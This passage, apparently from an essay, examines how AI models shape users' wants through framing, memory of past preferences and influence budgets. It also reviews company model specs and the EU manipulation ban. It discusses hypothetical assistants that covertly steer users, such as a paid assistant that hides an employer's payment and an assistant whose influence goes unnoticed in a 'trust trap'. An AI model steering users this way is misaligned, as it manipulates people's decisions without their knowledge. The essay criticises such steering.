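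The researchers would ask everyone again after a week, three months and a year, and record who moved. At three months, they would also tell half of each group how they had chosen the order of the considerations and how far that order had shifted people's views on average. Participants in the writing experiment learned only that the assistant was biased, while these people would also learn that their own views had probably shifted. If many of them then dropped their enthusiasm for the job, that would be good evidence that the enthusiasm had depended on an influence they did not accept.

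The main obstacle is the number of people required. Suppose half of the people with such an offer would take it anyway, and the career-first framing raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. If the framing raised it only to 51%, they would need about 39,000 in each group.

A university would struggle to find that many people with a job offer and a reluctant partner. The maker of a popular assistant wouldn't need to recruit anyone, because such people already ask the assistant for advice, and the company could vary the order of its replies. The company would have to get their consent first, because it would be trying to steer thousands of real decisions.

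## Whether an assistant can avoid shaping wants, and what limits are proposed

Suppose the maker of a popular assistant runs that experiment and finds that career-first replies make people want the job more. Partner-first replies would probably make them want it less. So it matters whether the maker could avoid influencing users' wants at all, or can only choose how to influence them.

### No framing is neutral

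An assistant answering an open question has to put some consideration first. If a user is deciding whether to move for a job and their partner wants to stay, the assistant's maker could have it give the career and the partner equal space, but that suggests they matter equally, which is already a view about how to live. The balance also depends on how the maker divides up the subject. If salary, seniority and future openings count as three points and the partner's wish to stay counts as one, a reply that gives every point equal space spends three quarters of its length on the career.

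Asking people what they want can change what they want, so an assistant may shape a user's wants even if it begins by asking what matters most to them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this. People's preferences between the same options vary depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between the options, rate them or price them. In Kahneman and Tversky's classic experiments, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die, although the numbers were equivalent.

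Refusing to advise has effects too, because the user will turn to another source, perhaps an article by a recruitment firm. An assistant that declined to discuss relationships but still answered questions about salaries would bias the decision more than one that discussed both badly. Carroll and colleagues proposed a rule that a system may act only in ways that are at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always satisfies this rule, so Kanwal and Tran expect that a system following it would often do nothing. Such an assistant would be nearly useless.

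A more promising idea comes from elections. Some American states rotate the order of candidates' names between districts or precincts so that the same person is not always listed first. An assistant could similarly put the career first for half of its users and the partner first for the rest. Each reply would still influence its reader, but the effects would no longer add up to thousands of extra moves. This answers much of Lazar's worry about small effects on many people. It should also please the sceptic, because the assistant's advice would be more like the varied advice of a billion friends. Lukes would be less satisfied, because giving someone else the opposite reply does not help a user who was led to act against their real interests.

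If no framing is neutral, an assistant cannot meet the demand that it have no effect on what people want. Some framings are still better than others, since a reply that never mentions the partner is plainly worse than one that mentions the partner second.

### An assistant that holds people to what they used to want

A maker might try to avoid shaping what users want by having the assistant match each reply to what they already want, as far as earlier conversations show. Suppose a user spent two years asking for help with promotions but has recently begun to care more about home. An assistant that remembers those two years would still respond as if promotion were the user's priority, and might slow the change.

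The Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this danger mathematically. It represents a user's values as a point in a space, and the values that best fit current social conditions as a second, moving point. At each step, the user's values drift towards what experience teaches, their friends' values, and the assistant's estimate of the user's values. That estimate is a running average of the user's past values, so it is always out of date while the user's values are changing.

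In the simplest case, one user without friends faces conditions that change at a steady speed. The user then ends up a fixed distance behind:

lag = (*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + *α* ÷ *λ*)

Here *v* is how fast conditions change, *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience, *α* is how hard the assistant pulls the user towards its picture, and *λ* is how quickly it updates that picture. With the paper's default values (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, *α* = *λ* = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without an assistant. If the assistant pulls five times as hard, the lag rises to 0.24.

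The user would have trouble noticing that the assistant was holding them back. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its picture of them no longer fits, but the gap between the user and that picture is *v* ÷ *λ*, which does not depend on how hard the assistant pulls. At the default values, people keep using it about 99.8% of the time, whether it holds them back a little or a lot. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

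They also simulated a sudden, large change in conditions. People with a weak pull (*α* = 0.1) recovered fairly quickly, while those with a strong one (*α* = 0.5) stayed far behind for the rest of the run. "Trapped", the paper's word for the second group, is a little strong. Under the model's equations, again leaving out friends, their remaining gap would eventually shrink by nearly two thirds every 128 steps if conditions then stayed constant. The same reduction would take 46 steps with the weaker pull and 20 with no assistant.

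No real users took part, so this shows what would happen if assistants pulled people towards their past values, not that they do. The model also assumes that some set of values suits the times best and that people do well to move towards it. In a society becoming crueller, a lag would be good. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this and say resisting social change can be morally necessary.

The paper suggests two remedies. The assistant could update its picture faster, and raising *λ* to 0.5 cuts the default lag from 0.08 to 0.048. Or it could weaken its influence whenever the user falls behind the times, but then it would have to know which values the times call for, and few people would want a company to decide that. Faster updating is safer, although the paper warns that very rapid updating might make the assistant swing back and forth.

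Foucault distrusted tying people to an identity. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what a person values in ways the person could not have known beforehand. Moving to another city may do this, and so may staying for someone's sake. An assistant that has only a record of the user's past wants can predict little about what the user will care about afterwards.

### A budget for influence

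Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose limiting by how much. Their limit, which they call bounded influence, compares what a user wants at some moment with what the same user would have wanted at that moment under a baseline. The baseline is some other way of treating the user, such as an assistant that intervenes as little as possible or, in education, a human tutor. The divergence at time *t* is the distance between the two:

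Δ(*t*) = distance between expected wants at *t* with the assistant and expected wants at *t* under the baseline

The divergence must never exceed a cap, and the sum of the divergences over the whole period must not exceed a budget.

Suppose the user can take the job, stay, or ask the new employer to allow remote work. The strength of each want is a share, and the three shares add up to 1. The divergence is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The baseline is a user who reads about such decisions online. The cap is 0.25 and the budget is 0.40. These numbers are invented.

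| Week | With the assistant (take / stay / remote) | Baseline (take / stay / remote) | Divergence | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 / 0.37 / 0.18 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 / 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 / 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In week 1, the differences are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.10. The assistant never exceeds the cap, but it exceeds the budget in week 3. The user would have found the job a little more appealing anyway, moving from 0.40 to 0.45, and the limit rightly excludes that part of the change.

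The example also has some odd consequences. In week 3 the assistant does not widen the gap, yet it uses up another 0.20 of the budget because the gap is still there. Any lasting divergence will eventually exhaust the budget, and even one of 0.01 would do so in 40 weeks. To stay within the budget in week 3, the assistant would have to reduce the divergence to 0.10, so a rule against steering people would require it to steer the user halfway back to the baseline.

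Kanwal and Tran also describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the user is from the baseline at any moment. An assistant could raise a user's divergence from 0 to 0.25 in one evening. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the divergence grows each week.

A more serious problem is that the limit applies equally to good reasons and slanted framing. Suppose the assistant reads the contract in week 1 and points out that the user must repay the moving costs if they leave within two years. The user had missed this, and their wants change to 0.20 / 0.55 / 0.25. The divergence is 0.40, so one true and useful remark breaks the cap and uses up the entire budget. The slanted reply in the table, with a divergence of 0.10, was within the rules that week.

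Kanwal and Tran have separate rules about reasons. One forbids the system from increasing factual errors that affect what people want. Another requires that the user, looking back at the end, not reject the way things went. But a system has to obey every rule at once, so it may not cause a large shift in what the user wants even if it tells the truth. The assistant has also already shaped the user who looks back, which is the same difficulty as with the obedient wife.

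A better baseline might be a user who learns the same facts in some other way, so that only the effect of framing counts as divergence. But someone would have to decide which facts that user learns and in what order, and there is no neutral way to do that either.

The choice of baseline can protect existing domination. Kanwal and Tran admit that using what people would want if left alone as the baseline does not work when their existing preferences come from things like discrimination, addiction or violence. If one of the Victorian wives Mill described had asked an assistant for advice, a reply suggesting that she could refuse her husband would have used up the budget, while a reply on how to please him would have used almost none of it.

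No one can observe what a single user would have wanted under the baseline either. A maker could run experiments to estimate this for groups, but averages can hide shifts in opposite directions. An assistant that randomly put the career or the partner first might show no divergence on average while influencing what every user wants.

The sceptic has the most reason to favour bounded influence, provided the baseline is an ordinary human adviser, because the limit would then apply only to influence beyond what people already get from one another. Lazar would welcome a limit on the size of the effect but would ask who set the cap and the budget, and by what right. Lukes could not accept the limit as a test of domination, because it allows a small shift against a person's interests and forbids a large one in their favour.

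### Following people's wishes about their own wants

Another approach lets users say which influences they welcome. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use "meta-preferences" for people's preferences about what their own preferences are or will be, and add preferences about how one's preferences should form. (Kanwal and Tran use the word differently, for their limits on the system.) The user with the job offer may know that impressive titles sway them too much and want to care less about titles. They may also be happy for an assistant to argue with them but not flatter them.

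An assistant that followed these wishes could handle the contract easily. The user wants to know about such clauses, so they would welcome even a large change of mind that came from learning about one, but would object to any change brought about by flattery, however small. Another user might want no persuasion at all, and their assistant would behave differently.

Meta-preferences are also a problem for the usual idea of a person's true interests, which many writers define as what the person would want with full information, calm reflection, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues answer that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and that not everybody shares them. Some people feel that their truest preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives. The user might realize during a quarrel what their partner means to them, and lose sight of it while listing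 pros and cons.

An assistant that can shape a user's wants can presumably also shape their meta-preferences, which are their wishes about those wants. After a year of brisk, well-organized advice, the user may wish to be someone who decides quickly and by clear criteria. One could check whether that wish is the user's own by asking what they think of it, which would reveal a preference about a meta-preference. Franklin and colleagues describe a third-order preference like this, people's desire for consistency in their ethics. The assistant may have influenced that as well, along with any higher-order preference used to check it.

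The maker could stop the regress by recording the user's wishes on the first day, before the assistant has influenced them. But that would hold the user to their past views, as in the DeepMind model.

No level of wishes is free of influence, as the sceptic would expect, but people can notice a suspicious wish without examining every level. If users come to wish that they consulted the assistant before every important decision, that wish benefits the assistant's maker, so it deserves more scrutiny than a wish to be less impressed by job titles.

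This proposal comes closest so far to satisfying Lukes, provided users form the relevant wishes independently of the maker's power. Foucault would point out that a user who has to state what kind of person they want to be is making another confession. He would at least want the user to be able to take the answer back easily.

### What makers promise

Makers already publish rules on how their assistants should treat users. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. In an earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company promised to avoid steering users with an agenda. That promise would rule out the paid assistant. It less clearly rules out the skewed one, because a habit picked up from training text is hardly an agenda.

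OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and OpenAI has added default behaviours to do this.

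The new text deals directly with real interests. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may consider what the user would think after learning more or reflecting for longer. It may mention, for instance, that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

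Much of this is consistent with Lukes's view. It lets the assistant help people reflect but not overrule them. Yet the rule does not specify which considerations the assistant should raise about a job offer, or in what order, and the assistant influences the user through those choices. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in hard cases, and a user torn between a career and a partner is a hard case.

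Under the Spec's new guidance on context, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model should use what it knows of a user's history without overgeneralizing from it, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. The warning against overgeneralizing sensibly protects people from being held to their past. Using the history silently makes conversation smoother, but the user then can't tell, for example, that a reply put their career first because of something they said in March.

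Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic replaced the document that shapes Claude's behaviour in January and moved away from training the model to follow a simple list. According to Mowshowitz, the new document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, emphasizes character and virtue, while the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. A model with good character might cope better with a dilemma that no rule covers. But outsiders can check more easily whether transcripts follow a rule than whether they show good character, which matters if the worry is that nobody outside the company can detect a skew.

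Lazar would not be satisfied with either document, however good its contents, because each company writes its own rules, interprets them and can change them. OpenAI shows some awareness of this problem in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains that OpenAI does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". However, a default that reaches a billion people still settles many questions about how to live, even if each user can override it.

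Overriding a default also works only if the new setting lasts. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three models to be helpful but cold and impersonal, then ran each through 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns. The instruction at first lowered empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the default. Empathic language then rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points over the conversation. This drift towards the default was about twice as large in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

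Most of the instruction's effect survived, so users' settings are worth having. But the researchers put their instruction in the system prompt, which has more authority than an ordinary user's request, and they tested tone, not the order of considerations. Reani and colleagues distinguish limits that protect people, such as blocking an abusive persona, from defaults that people have good reason to escape but can't. Foucault's concern about relations that people cannot reverse applies to these defaults.

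### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike a company's promises. The 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The version the EU adopted in 2024 is broader in some ways, because it also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the aim or only the effect.

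The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second condition is the same counterfactual that Dahl and Lukes asked for.

The paid assistant might meet most of these conditions, since hiding the employer's payment is deceptive and could well impair an informed decision. Harm is harder to establish. A person who moves to another city for more money and likes it there has not obviously been harmed, and a court would be reluctant to decide how much a lost relationship weighs against a better salary. The skewed assistant probably does not meet an earlier condition, because nobody at the company that made it set out to manipulate or deceive anyone.

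The significant-harm threshold does what Lukes's condition about interests was meant to do, and it has the same weakness. The law can act when the damage is obvious, as when an assistant talks someone out of necessary medical treatment, but it mostly cannot when people disagree about what is good for a person. The sceptic will approve because the ban does not cover parents, newspapers or ordinary advice. Lazar can approve of who made the rule, since elected governments and a parliament adopted it, but the power he worries about consists largely of effects too small to count as significant harm to anyone.
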